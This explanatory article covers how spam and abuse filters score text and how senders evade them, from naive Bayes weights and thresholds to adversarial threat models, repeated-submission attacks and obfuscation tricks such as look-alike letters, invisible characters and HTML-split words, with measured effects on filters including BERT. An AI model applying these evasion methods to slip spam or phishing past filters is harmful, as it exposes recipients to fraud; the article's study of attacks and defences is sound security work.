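# Spam and text filter evasion: attackers who are free to write any input

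## How a text filter scores a message

Spam filter evasion means writing unwanted messages so that an automatic filter lets them through. A spam filter is a program that estimates whether a message is unwanted bulk mail and, if so, keeps it out of the recipient's inbox. Related programs look for phishing (messages that pose as a bank or an employer to obtain passwords or money) and for abusive text, such as insults and threats on social platforms. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) includes evasion in its definition of spam, which is unwanted communication that its sender means to deliver indiscriminately, "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery".

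Every such message carries a payload, such as an offer, a link or an insult. This is the part that must reach the reader for the sender to gain anything. The sender can change most of the remaining text. What the sender has to change, and by how much, depends on how the filter classifies the text.

### From rules to word counts

Early filters used hand-written rules, such as "block anything with this phrase in the subject line". Such rules work well at first. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing them. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that searching for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and only 1.2% of his legitimate mail (mail the recipient wants, which some sources call "ham"). The last few percent of spam were harder to catch, because each stricter rule caught a little more spam but also more of the mail he wanted.

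SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, softened the yes-or-no character of rules by giving each one points. Cormack describes a version with about 800 rules and a usual limit of 5 points. One fraudulent message in the review, with a link that imitated the name of a money-transfer company, collected 10.2: one point because the sender gave no real name, two because the link ended in ".biz", 7.1 because the link stood on two lists of known spam sites, and 0.1 for a missing address line. The arithmetic is simple enough, but somebody has to decide that a ".biz" link is worth two points, and Graham objected that neither users nor developers know what a point means. (SpamAssassin's developers later set the points by machine learning.)

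Statistical filters get their numbers by counting words in mail that people have already sorted. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) built one of the first, described in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*. They objected that rules needed constant retuning as junk mail changed and gave no degree of confidence. Using words alone, their filter caught 94.3% of the junk in a test set. When they added about 35 hand-picked phrases and about 20 non-text features, such as the type of the sender's domain, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail.

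The idea nevertheless went mostly unused until Graham's essay of August 2002. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, attributed the delay to error rates. Another filter from 1998, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, had caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail, which many people would not accept. Graham's caught 99.5% of spam and at first blocked no legitimate mail. Over a longer count, it blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, though he did not much trust that figure either, because the sample was so small. He thought his filter did better mainly because it used message headers, which Pantel and Lin had ignored, and partly because it had much more training mail. By August 2003, according to Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, the internet provider AOL had released filters of this type. Keeping up with spam became the user's job instead of the rule-writer's,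 and Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalled that users now only had to press the "spam" button.

### The naive Bayes score

A statistical filter first splits the message into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or other strings of characters. The choice of tokens matters a good deal. Graham's first filter ignored capitalization and where in the message a word appeared, so "free" had a spam probability of 0.76 everywhere. His second filter kept these distinctions and gave "free" a probability of 0.65 in the body and 0.98 in the subject line. Keeping them increased the vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to 187,000. Some useful tokens are ones no rule-writer would have thought of. For example, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

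The filter then needs the odds that a message with these tokens is spam. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives them as

P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × P(message | spam) / P(message | legitimate)

Here P(message | spam) means the probability of seeing this message, given that it is spam. Nobody can estimate that directly, since nearly every message is new. Naive Bayes gets round the problem with an assumption that is plainly false but useful: within spam, and within legitimate mail, each token occurs independently of the others. The probability of the message is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

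score = log( P(spam) / P(legitimate) ) + the sum, over all tokens, of log( P(token | spam) / P(token | legitimate) )

The first term, the prior log odds, reflects how common spam is, regardless of what the message contains. Each term in the sum is the weight of one token, positive if the token is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the score is above a fixed threshold. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe the filter as a set of weights and a threshold, which is all an attacker needs to know about the method.

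In an example from Cormack, "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and in 5 of 1,000 legitimate ones. The ratio is 20 to 1, and the word's weight is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 3.0. The absence of "money" is only slight evidence that a message is legitimate. The word is missing from 900 spam messages and 995 legitimate ones, which gives a weight of about −0.1, and many filters ignore absent words. A word that has appeared three times in spam and never in legitimate mail would get an infinite weight, so designers commonly add 1 to each count, which makes the ratio 4 to 1.

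Graham's version still sums log odds, but it differs from the textbook method in a few ways. It uses only the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from neutral. It counts each appearance of a token in legitimate mail twice, to make the filter less likely to block that mail. It also drops the prior, because the share of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that the average was uninformative.

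The later arguments use an invented filter in which "cheap" has a weight of 1.0, "mortgage" has a weight of 1.5, and all other words have a weight of zero for now. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common in this example, so the prior term is also zero. The message "cheap mortgage" scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so the filter blocks it.

### Fitted weights and neural networks

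The independence assumption often fails in real mail. Cormack's example is "Viagra" and "sildenafil", the brand and generic names of one drug. A message with one often has the other, and naive Bayes adds both weights in full, as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Logistic regression, which older papers call maximum entropy, keeps the weighted sum and the threshold but fits all the weights together. One simple procedure starts with every weight at zero and goes through the labelled messages one at a time. For each message, it computes a spam probability from the current weights, compares that with the true label, and shifts the weights of the tokens present in proportion to the error. Two words that always appear together end up splitting the weight between them.

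Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set both to block the same share of legitimate mail, and logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

Neural networks do more calculation before the weighted sum. *A Comparison of Traditional Machine Learning Algorithms and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes a small network that keeps at most 50 tokens of a message and turns each into a list of 64 numbers. A recurrent layer processes the tokens in order, updating a running summary as it goes, and produces a single list of 64 numbers for the message. The network then takes a weighted sum of that list and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. This last step is logistic regression again, but it uses features the network learned in training instead of words. Transformers,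 the networks behind today's language models, relate each token to the others in the text but can end with the same step.

In such a filter, the effect of "mortgage" depends on the words around it, so the word has no fixed weight. The invented example therefore simplifies how modern systems work, though they also turn a message into a number and compare it with a limit.

How much the extra machinery buys depends on the task. Zeynalov and Mammadli (2026), in *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models*, compared logistic regression with a transformer on text messages that businesses had sent to customers. They measured how often a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Logistic regression managed 87% and the transformer 90%. (Cormack gives 99.9% or more as typical for email, but the labels here came from phone carriers'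 own blocking decisions, which are a rough guide to what is spam.)

Speed also matters for a service that handles mail in bulk. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared a variant of naive Bayes with a language model that had 27 billion parameters and had seen no labelled examples. Naive Bayes sorted news articles by topic with 89.1% accuracy, against 89.0% for the language model, and took 0.03 milliseconds per article, against about 13 seconds. On product reviews the language model was more accurate, at 97.8% to 88.2%. None of the tests used spam, so they are better evidence about speed than about which method filters mail better. It is sensible to let the fast method decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to the slow model, which the paper also tried. Large providers do use language models. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits one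 that the company trained on phishing, malware and spam with blocking 20% more spam in Gmail than before.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam or abusive message that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that is blocked, and the false negative rate is the share of spam that gets through. A single accuracy figure hides the difference between them. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005), from Virus Bulletin, a company that tests security products, describes a filter that catches all of 7,000 spam messages but blocks 73 of about 3,000 legitimate ones, for an accuracy of 99.27%. Almost anyone would prefer a second filter with the same accuracy that blocks only one legitimate message in a thousand but misses some spam.

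A spam message in the inbox causes a moment's annoyance, but a blocked legitimate message usually goes to a folder that nobody reads, and the recipient may never learn that it existed. Graham thought that for most users losing legitimate mail was "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam, and noticed that the problem grows as filters improve, because people stop checking what the filter has caught. The harm varies from message to message. Cormack points out that a traveller will look for a missing ticket receipt, but not for an unexpected note from a spouse saying "come home right away". Letting through a phishing message or a virus can be worse than blocking legitimate mail, since it may do serious harm.

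Suppose one false positive is as bad as L false negatives, and let p be the probability that a message is spam. Blocking the message has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, and delivering it has an expected loss of p. Blocking is better when p / (1 − p) is greater than L, so the threshold on the log-odds score should be log L. Graham's order of magnitude, L = 10, gives a threshold of 2.3, or a spam probability of 0.91; he used 0.9. Sahami and colleagues required 99.9%, which treats losing one legitimate message as about a thousand times worse than delivering one piece of junk. They doubted that naive Bayes probabilities were accurate enough to take literally, but judged the threshold reasonable after looking at the values the filter produced.

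Even with that threshold, the filter of Sahami and colleagues blocked 3 of 177 legitimate messages in a week-long trial on one user's mail, while catching 36 of 45 junk messages. Two of the three were news stories about hype in the search-engine business. The third was a piece of spam that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". Word counts alone probably could not have identified that message as legitimate.

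Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Zeynalov and Mammadli published the figures for a filter in commercial use, a transformer that also takes account of the time since the sender's previous message. They tested it on 10,000 messages that carriers had flagged as spam and 10,000 that carriers had delivered:

| Threshold (spam probability) | Legitimate messages blocked | Spam messages let through |
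|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2,972 | 744 |
| 0.50 | 2,652 | 872 |
| 0.70 | 2,412 | 1,116 |
| 0.75 | 2,032 | 1,836 |
| 0.80 | 1,024 | 4,292 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 stops 128 more spam messages but blocks 320 more legitimate ones. This makes the filter worse even if the two errors are equally bad, and much worse if blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting spam through. Moving the threshold between 0.30 and 0.70 changes the results little because few messages score in that range, as Graham also found in his own mail. Above 0.70, the amount of spam that gets through rises quickly as the threshold increases.

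Email products work under far tighter limits than this. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021) gave a final score of 99.05 to a product that caught 99.90% of spam and blocked 0.17% of legitimate mail, which equals the catch rate minus five points for each percentage point of false positives. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025) reported that one product caught 99.758% of spam and blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail. In the June *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), Bitdefender GravityZone Premium caught 99.982% of spam with no false positives. Products like these also use evidence from outside the text, so the figures don't measure text scoring alone.

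Unlike a lower threshold, a better score can reduce both false positives and false negatives. When Google changed how Gmail's text classifier represents words, false positives fell by nearly 20% and false negatives by nearly 18%, according to Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade*.

In the invented filter, a bank's letter to a customer scores 1.5 if its only weighted word is "mortgage", so a threshold of 1.2 blocks it. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would also block a friend's note about cheap flights. Raising it to 1.6 would let the letter through and still block "cheap mortgage", but it would also make the filter easier to evade. At 1.2, the sender of "cheap mortgage" has to lower the score by 1.3, by removing tokens with positive weights or adding tokens with negative ones. At 1.6, a reduction of 0.9 is enough. Lowd and Meek briefly tried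 a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, which means a higher threshold, and found the filters easier to evade.

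## What the spammer is free to choose

How hard it is to get "cheap mortgage" under the threshold depends on what else the spammer can write. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The spammer wants the filter to pass a message that carries the payload. The spammer may know the filter's exact weights, or only which test messages reached an inbox, and can send any text that keeps the payload intact.

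Much of the research on fooling classifiers has studied an attacker far more restricted than a spammer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers that proposed defences in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that many real attackers work like this, and sorted attackers by what they can submit.

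### Five kinds of attacker

Most of their own examples involve images, video or sound, but each type has a counterpart in text:

| Type of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example with text |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | Someone swaps letters in a given email for identical-looking letters from another alphabet |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Someone reposts a banned pamphlet with odd spacing and misspellings that readers can see past |
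| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks genuine to a person | The owner of some fake accounts fills them with small talk that a moderator would take for real |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that has the required content | A spammer sends any email that offers cheap mortgages |
| Unconstrained input | Any input at all | A student hands in whatever string of words gets a high mark from a grading program, knowing that no teacher will read it |

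Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or system where the attacker needed the changes to be undetectable. A subtle change may help, for example by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't manage one will use a cruder change or start from a different input. People who illegally stream boxing matches past a copyright detector crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it.

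The paper classifies spam as content-constrained input, along with malware, which can take any form as long as it still does its damage. "Unconstrained" would also be nearly right for spammers, because they have no starting message and nothing that the new message must resemble. Some, for example, compose an image from scratch to avoid detection.

Describing the spammer as "unconstrained" leaves out the reader. In the invented filter, "see you at lunch" scores zero and gets through, but it doesn't offer a mortgage. "Low-cost home loan" also scores zero, and it makes the same offer as "cheap mortgage". The payload is the offer as the recipient understands it, plus a working way to respond, such as a link or a phone number. The spammer can change all of the wording as long as the recipient still understands the message.

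Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) noted in *The security of machine learning* that a disguised message may sell less, which limits how much disguise is practical. If a disguise doubles the number of messages that arrive but each reader is only a third as likely to respond, sales fall by a third. The boxing viewers will tolerate a bad picture because they want the stream, but someone who never asked for a mortgage offer probably has less patience with a garbled one.

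*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image to a program that tells birds from bicycles. An attack counted only if human judges agreed unanimously on what the image showed and the program confidently gave the other answer. The program could decline to answer, but on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. The contest needed human judges because, when an image isn't a slightly changed copy of a labelled one, nobody knows the right answer until a person looks at it.

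Other image researchers use "unrestricted" more narrowly, for attacks that allow much less freedom than a spammer has. *SCOOTER* (2025) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as an altered version of an original image, with no mathematical limit on the change, though people should not notice it.

### The small-change game

The standard research game starts with an input x and its correct label y, drawn at random from ordinary data. The attacker adds a change d, whose size must stay below a limit ε, and looks for the change that makes the classifier f most wrong. Researchers then report how often this works:

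error = the probability, over random pairs (x, y), that f(x + d) ≠ y, where d is the worst change with ‖d‖ < ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a fixed mathematical measure of size. For an image, the norm might be the largest change to any one pixel. For text, researchers use measures such as edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), limits like these were easy to enforce and made studies comparable.

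Small changes also save a lot of labelling. If d is small enough, x + d should have the same correct label as x, so a computer can test millions of altered inputs without anyone having to label them. Goodfellow, who helped introduce the game and co-authored the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, gave this as the reason for it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He called it a toy game for basic research, not a model of real attacks. He thought people often mistakenly believed the changes should be small so that nobody would notice them. Ideally, researchers would test every possible input, but they have no way to label them all.

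A limit on the number of edits excludes some changes that spammers would make and allows some that they wouldn't. "Cheap mortgage" and "low-cost home loan" have no word in common, so a rule that allows only a few edits excludes a rewrite that any spammer would consider. Changing one digit of a phone number is a single edit, but it makes the message worthless to the sender. The limit also wrongly assumes that spammers start from a random message they are given. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would restrict themselves to small changes to a randomly chosen program, and it is just as implausible for spammers.

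Studies of text-message spam have nevertheless adopted the limit. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) limits changes, as image researchers do, so that the altered message looks like the original. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, use similar rules for their visible attacks. The attacker may alter only words from a list of the 500 most frequent spam keywords, may change at most one character in each, and must leave links, email addresses and phone numbers alone. Real spammers would follow the rule about links and phone numbers, because a message with a broken link earns nothing, but they have no reason to follow the other two.

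Tests of this kind are still useful, because a filter that fails against single-character changes will also fail against spammers, who can make those changes and many others. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a filter will withstand spammers. Gilmer and colleagues took the best defence against small changes to images of handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks limited to such changes. They drew a line across each image at a random angle, which left the digit clearly readable, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The attack required no knowledge of how the classifier worked.

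They exempt a 2004 paper on spam by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues from their criticism of earlier work, because it gives a realistic reason for limiting how many features the attacker changes.

A better rule would allow exactly the messages that still carry the payload. But Gilmer and colleagues point out that there is no obvious function for checking whether a changed input has kept its content. This also makes it hard to prove anything about a filter, since a proof must cover a definite set of inputs.

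### Any message, or one in particular

Gilmer and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with distinguishing a spammer who wants to get any message past the filter from one who wants to get a particular message past it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had described the first spammer's goal as "any false negative". In Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper, this spammer tries variations on several campaigns to see which ones get through, while limiting the number of tests to avoid attracting attention. They call the first kind of attack indiscriminate and the second targeted, but treat the two as ends of a scale. A mortgage spammer is somewhere in between, because the message has to sell mortgages but can describe them in many ways.

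Getting one particular message past a filter is much harder than getting any one of many through. If a filter misses 2% of mortgage spam, a sender with one fixed message will most likely fail. A sender with 100 different messages gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, if the filter's mistakes are independent of each other. Barreno and colleagues (2006) also observed that a targeted attack is more sensitive to small movements of the boundary between blocked and accepted messages. If such a movement blocks a few of the sender's 100 messages, others may still get through.

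The simplest way to use this freedom is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The attacker submits ordinary, undisguised examples until the classifier gets one wrong. For any error rate r above zero, this takes 1/r tries on average, and the attacker can then send the same example repeatedly.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what this does to the overall error rate. If the attacker submits m examples in total, the share that the classifier gets wrong is about

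(m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier has an error rate of 2%, an attacker needs about 50 tries to find a message it misclassifies. An attacker with 10,000 submissions can use the other 9,950 to send copies of that message, which raises the error rate across the submissions from 2% to about 99.5%. To keep that rate down to 5%, the classifier would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 on ordinary messages. For any ordinary error rate above zero, the share of the attacker's submissions that are misclassified approaches 100% as the number of submissions grows.

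Only some of a filter's mistakes are useful to a spammer. A mortgage seller gains nothing when the filter misses a watch advertisement, so the relevant r is the share of mortgage spam that gets through. The spammer also has to find out which messages got through.

A spammer may need very few tries to get a message through. Salman and colleagues sent 5,000 ordinary, undisguised spam messages to systems that filter text messages by content. Three phone apps missed between 8.0% and 27.4% of them, and three online services missed between 16.6% and 85.4%. The seven freely available models with accuracy above 80% missed between 9.4% and 31.8%. A spammer whose messages are typical would therefore need between one and thirteen tries on average. The online service that missed the least spam also blocked 65% of legitimate messages, so its lower miss rate doesn't mean it was good at telling the two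 apart.

Email products do far better. One caught 99.982% of spam in Virus Bulletin's June 2026 test. At that rate, a spammer would need about 5,600 tries to get a message through, which is still not many for someone who sends millions. In practice, sending copies is harder than the formula suggests. Salman and colleagues used a new phone number with no history to test the text alone, but phone networks also check how many messages a number sends and how similar they are.

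### The disagreement about error rates

Gilmer and colleagues point out that many of the defences they reviewed resisted small changes better but made more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which made the test set attack easier. They recommend assuming that a higher error rate on ordinary inputs makes a system less secure, unless there is a good argument to the contrary. They also suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if it is wrong about a larger part of the possible inputs.

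Goodfellow disagreed, in a separate section of the paper. He thought security depends on whether an attacker can easily find a mistake, reuse it, and use it against other classifiers. He considered the number of possible inputs a classifier gets wrong mostly irrelevant. A simple procedure can find inputs that fool most undefended classifiers, even though such inputs are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs.

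Goodfellow also did not think that ordinary test data show what a deployed system will face. In his view, designers should estimate how often attacks will occur and choose their defences accordingly. In one comparison of image classifiers, a defence that lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of all inputs. Goodfellow defended research on small changes to inputs as basic science, but by 2018 he was disappointed with its results, because defences that did well when attackers were limited to small changes did not work outside that setting.

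In his 2019 paper, Goodfellow goes further and argues that lowering the error rate is no defence against an attacker who can repeat a mistake. The formula supports this for a fixed classifier. Reducing r from 2% to 0.2% raises the average search from 50 tries to 500, which makes almost no difference to an attacker sending a million messages. Making the filter's answers partly random doesn't help either, since the attacker can look for a message that gets through more often than not. Goodfellow suggested a model that keeps changing after deployment.

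Some of this depends on what the attacker risks with each failed try. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who tests trick glasses on a face-recognition system at a guarded gate, and risks arrest each time, with someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts and risks nothing. When each try is risky, needing 500 tries instead of 50 may deter the attacker, so Gilmer and colleagues are right to care about the error rate. Sending spam is usually much more like uploading images anonymously.

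### Who moves first

So far the filter has stayed the same while the spammer searched. In game theory terms, the defender moves first and the attacker replies. This order matters a lot. Suppose the defender can block only one of the phrases "cheap mortgage" and "low-cost home loan", because blocking both would stop too much legitimate mail. If the defender chooses first, the spammer uses the other phrase and always gets through. But if the spammer has to choose first, the defender blocks that phrase and the spammer never gets through.

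This is an instance of a general rule about zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, a paper from 2021, states it for classifiers. If L is the defender's loss, then

the maximum over messages of the minimum over filters of L ≤ the minimum over filters of the maximum over messages of L

The left side is the loss when the spammer commits first, and the right side is the loss when the filter does. With the two phrases, these losses are 0 and 1. Moving second is never worse than moving first and is often better. Spam isn't quite zero-sum, since a blocked letter from the bank hurts the recipient without helping the spammer, but replying to a known move gives much the same advantage.

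Gilmer and colleagues explain why a defender who moves second has an easy task. A spammer who ignores the filter keeps sending the same kind of message, so the defender can collect examples and train on them. Goodfellow thought that the defender usually wins when moving second, and that the problem remains unsolved mainly because moving first is so hard. In the standard research game, the defender moves first and must withstand every attack that anyone might think of later.

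In practice, when spammers find a way past a filter, the provider sees some of what got through and changes the filter, usually by retraining it, and the spammers try again. Barreno and colleagues describe a repeated game in which each side knows what happened in earlier rounds and tries to keep down its total cost over all rounds. The defender in this game doesn't need a filter that blocks all spam, as long as each successful message stops working soon enough. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, the defender can choose which side effectively moves first by updating more or less often.

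A small extension of the test set attack shows how much speed is worth. Suppose the provider blocks a message once k copies have got through, and the spammer then has to search for a new one, with the same chance r for each try. The share of all the spammer's messages that arrive is about

k / (1/r + k − 1)

With an error rate of 2% and a slow provider that lets 1,000 copies through, 95% of the spam arrives. If the provider reacts after ten copies, 17% arrives. The error rate then matters again, as Gilmer and colleagues thought it should. Reducing it to 0.2%, with the same ten copies, lowers the share that arrives to 2%. The provider would do equally well by leaving the error rate at 2% and blocking further copies of each message after its first delivery.

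## Disguising suspicious words

The sender of "cheap mortgage" has to lower the score from 2.5 to 1.2 or less. One way is to change the spelling. If the message says "cheap m0rtgage", with a zero for the "o", the filter splits it into the tokens "cheap" and "m0rtgage". The token "cheap" has a weight of 1.0, and "m0rtgage" adds nothing because the filter has no record of it. The score falls to 1.0, so the message gets through, and the recipient can still understand the offer.

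Attackers can write a suspicious word so that people can read it but the filter does not recognise it, which researchers call obfuscation. It works because people can guess a word from its shape and context, while a simple filter looks up exact strings of characters. In some filters, an unrecognised word even counts slightly as evidence that a message is legitimate. Graham gave any token missing from his filter's records a spam probability of 0.4, or a weight of about −0.4.

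### What happens to the tokens

A filter that counts whole words treats a misspelling as one new token, whether the sender drops a letter, doubles it or replaces it with a digit. Spaces between letters are more disruptive because they split the word into several tokens, so "M O R T G A G E" becomes eight single letters. If the sender uses asterisks instead of spaces, the result depends on which characters the filter treats as word boundaries.

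Senders can replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a", but Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives them different numbers, so the filter gets an unknown token while the reader notices nothing. Senders can also insert invisible characters, such as the soft hyphen, which shows only where a word breaks at the end of a line. Placed inside a word, it either splits the word in two or turns it into one unknown token. In emails written in HTML, the code behind web pages, an empty formatting instruction in the middle of a word can do the same.

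Most neural networks use sub-word tokens, which come from a fixed list of common words and pieces of words. A familiar word is often a single token, but an altered one breaks into several. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly" when an extra "s" is added. A model may have learned little about "sembly" because it is so rare, and "ass" has an unrelated meaning. Replacing a letter with a look-alike leaves similar fragments on either side of a character that appeared in the model's training data mainly in, say, Russian text.

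Two studies seem to disagree about which tokenisers are more vulnerable to misspelling, but their results are probably compatible because they tested different kinds of whole-word tokeniser. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers that keep whole words together are more vulnerable to small errors, because familiar words break into unfamiliar pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found whole words slightly safer. Programs that altered characters until a news classifier made a mistake succeeded in 63.9% of cases when the classifier used whole words, and in 67.8% and 71.3% with two common sub-word methods. The tokenisers in *TokSuite* can all fall back on pieces of words. In the whole-word test in *RETVec*, a misspelt word became "unknown", so the classifier had to rely on the rest of the sentence, which may be better than relying on misleading fragments.

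### How much spam the disguises let through

Salman and colleagues disguised a set of 300 spam text messages and measured how many each filter still caught. They first checked whether the disguises would work outside the laboratory by sending samples to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but a trick that reverses the order of characters on the screen did not, so it is left out here.

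| Filter | Plain spam caught | Space added | Letter added | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo, a phone app | 89.6% | 47.3% | 62.7% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Weighted sum of word counts | 76.8% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| BERT, a transformer | 99.0% | 94.1% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| BERT, retrained on disguised spam | 97.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 94.6% | 99.5% |

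The word-counting filter did worst, as the invented example suggests. It caught exactly the same share of spam with invisible characters as with look-alike letters, presumably because either disguise left almost no words it could recognize.

BERT handled everything well except look-alike letters. This is likely because its standard tokeniser deletes most invisible characters before splitting the text but leaves look-alike Cyrillic letters unchanged. A freely available model built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT whose tokeniser does no such cleaning, fell from 99.7% to 17.6% when the spam contained invisible characters. If that explanation is right, this small text-processing step affected the results more than the network did.

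Retraining on disguised examples closed most of the gap, though the share of legitimate messages that BERT blocked rose from 0.30% to 0.82%. The retrained model also caught spam with look-alike letters more often than plain spam. One of the freely available models, which Salman and colleagues did not retrain, also caught more of the disguised messages. It caught 78.3% of the plain messages and 89.0% of those with an added letter.

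### Why a disguise can backfire

Suppose one recipient reports "cheap m0rtgage" as spam, and the provider retrains the invented filter on equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail. With the usual correction of adding 1 to each count, "m0rtgage" now has a ratio of 2 to 1 and a weight of log 2, or about 0.7. The next copy scores 1.7, so the filter blocks it. After four reports, the ratio is 5 to 1 and the weight is 1.6, higher than the 1.5 for "mortgage".

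The misspelling "m0rtgage" ends up with a higher spam weight than "mortgage" because banks and their customers also write "mortgage", while hardly anybody writes "m0rtgage" in legitimate mail.

Graham saw this happen in his own filter. By August 2003, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848, or odds of about 65 to 1, and "V1agra" had 0.9998, or about 5,000 to 1. The gap would have been smaller for most people, since much of Graham's legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned the drug. Breaking up words didn't help either, since a lone "S" in the subject line had a spam probability of 0.9427. He said attempts to conceal words had so far been "a complete failure", because to succeed, a sender would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling in the message.

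The programmer John Graham-Cumming ran into spammers' methods while developing POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter, and listed them in a January 2003 talk, *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003). His examples included "mortgage" written with spaces between its letters or with digits in place of letters, words with needless accents, and words split by HTML comments, which mail programs don't display. The talk grew into a catalogue, which Virus Bulletin has continued since 2008 as *The Spammers' Compendium*. By 2006 the catalogue held 55 tricks, according to *SPUTR* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), and about a third of those classified there served to hide suspicious words.

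Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, also measured how often spammers used such tricks. He analysed 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, using addresses set up to attract spam. About 80% contained a trick of some kind, including hidden innocent text and disguised web addresses, and 20% used simple ones such as odd spacing, punctuation or accents. But over the ten months, splitting words with HTML comments became less common, and messages with no tricks became more common. Graham-Cumming thought some spammers had noticed that tricks made their messages easier to spot, and he expected the cleverer ones to use fewer in 2005. Filter developers were already testing for the tricks. SpamAssassin had a test named after "Hypertextus Interruptus", the filter developer Bill Yerazunis's joke name for interrupting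 words with HTML.

Altered words were fairly rare in a much later sample. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined 386 phishing emails that people had reported to a French organisation in 2024. Sixteen of them, or 4.2%, split words with HTML tags, and only one used look-alike letters. A small sample of phishing from one source can't show how all spam has changed since 2004, but it suggests that attackers may not often use a disguise that works well in tests.

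Dalmiere and colleagues then ran the emails through SpamAssassin and estimated how each trick was related to the score. Splitting words made no detectable difference, though sixteen emails are too few to rule one out. Badly formed HTML, which the senders had probably used to confuse programs that extract the text, was associated with a score about 2.2 points higher, all else being equal, which is a large increase because 5 points usually means spam.

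### Matching words that are only similar

Graham assumes that the filter will soon have seen each disguise. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, doubted this in 2006. They listed the 25 most common forms of "Viagra" in one collection of spam and noted that there were hundreds more. If each of the eight letters in "mortgage" has three possible substitutes, there are 4^8, or 65,536, ways to write the word, and a program can pick a new one for every message. Senders can also run words together, and a filter with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, the size of Graham's first, would then have to learn up to 529 million pairs.

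Their solution was to stop using words as tokens. The filter takes every overlapping sequence of a few characters, so that "mortgage" in pieces of four becomes

mort, ortg, rtga, tgag, gage

Changing the "o" to a zero alters "mort" and "ortg", but the other three pieces and their learned weights stay the same. To match more of the altered pieces, Sculley and colleagues borrowed a method from biology, where researchers compare genes that have gained, lost or changed some letters. The filter also stores each piece with its second character removed, so "mort" and "m0rt" both yield "mrt" and match. As before, it then adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold.

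The pieces are weaker evidence than the whole word, since a piece like "gage" also occurs in "luggage". A sender can also destroy most of the pieces by altering several letters, but has to make the word much harder to read than before to get the same reduction in score.

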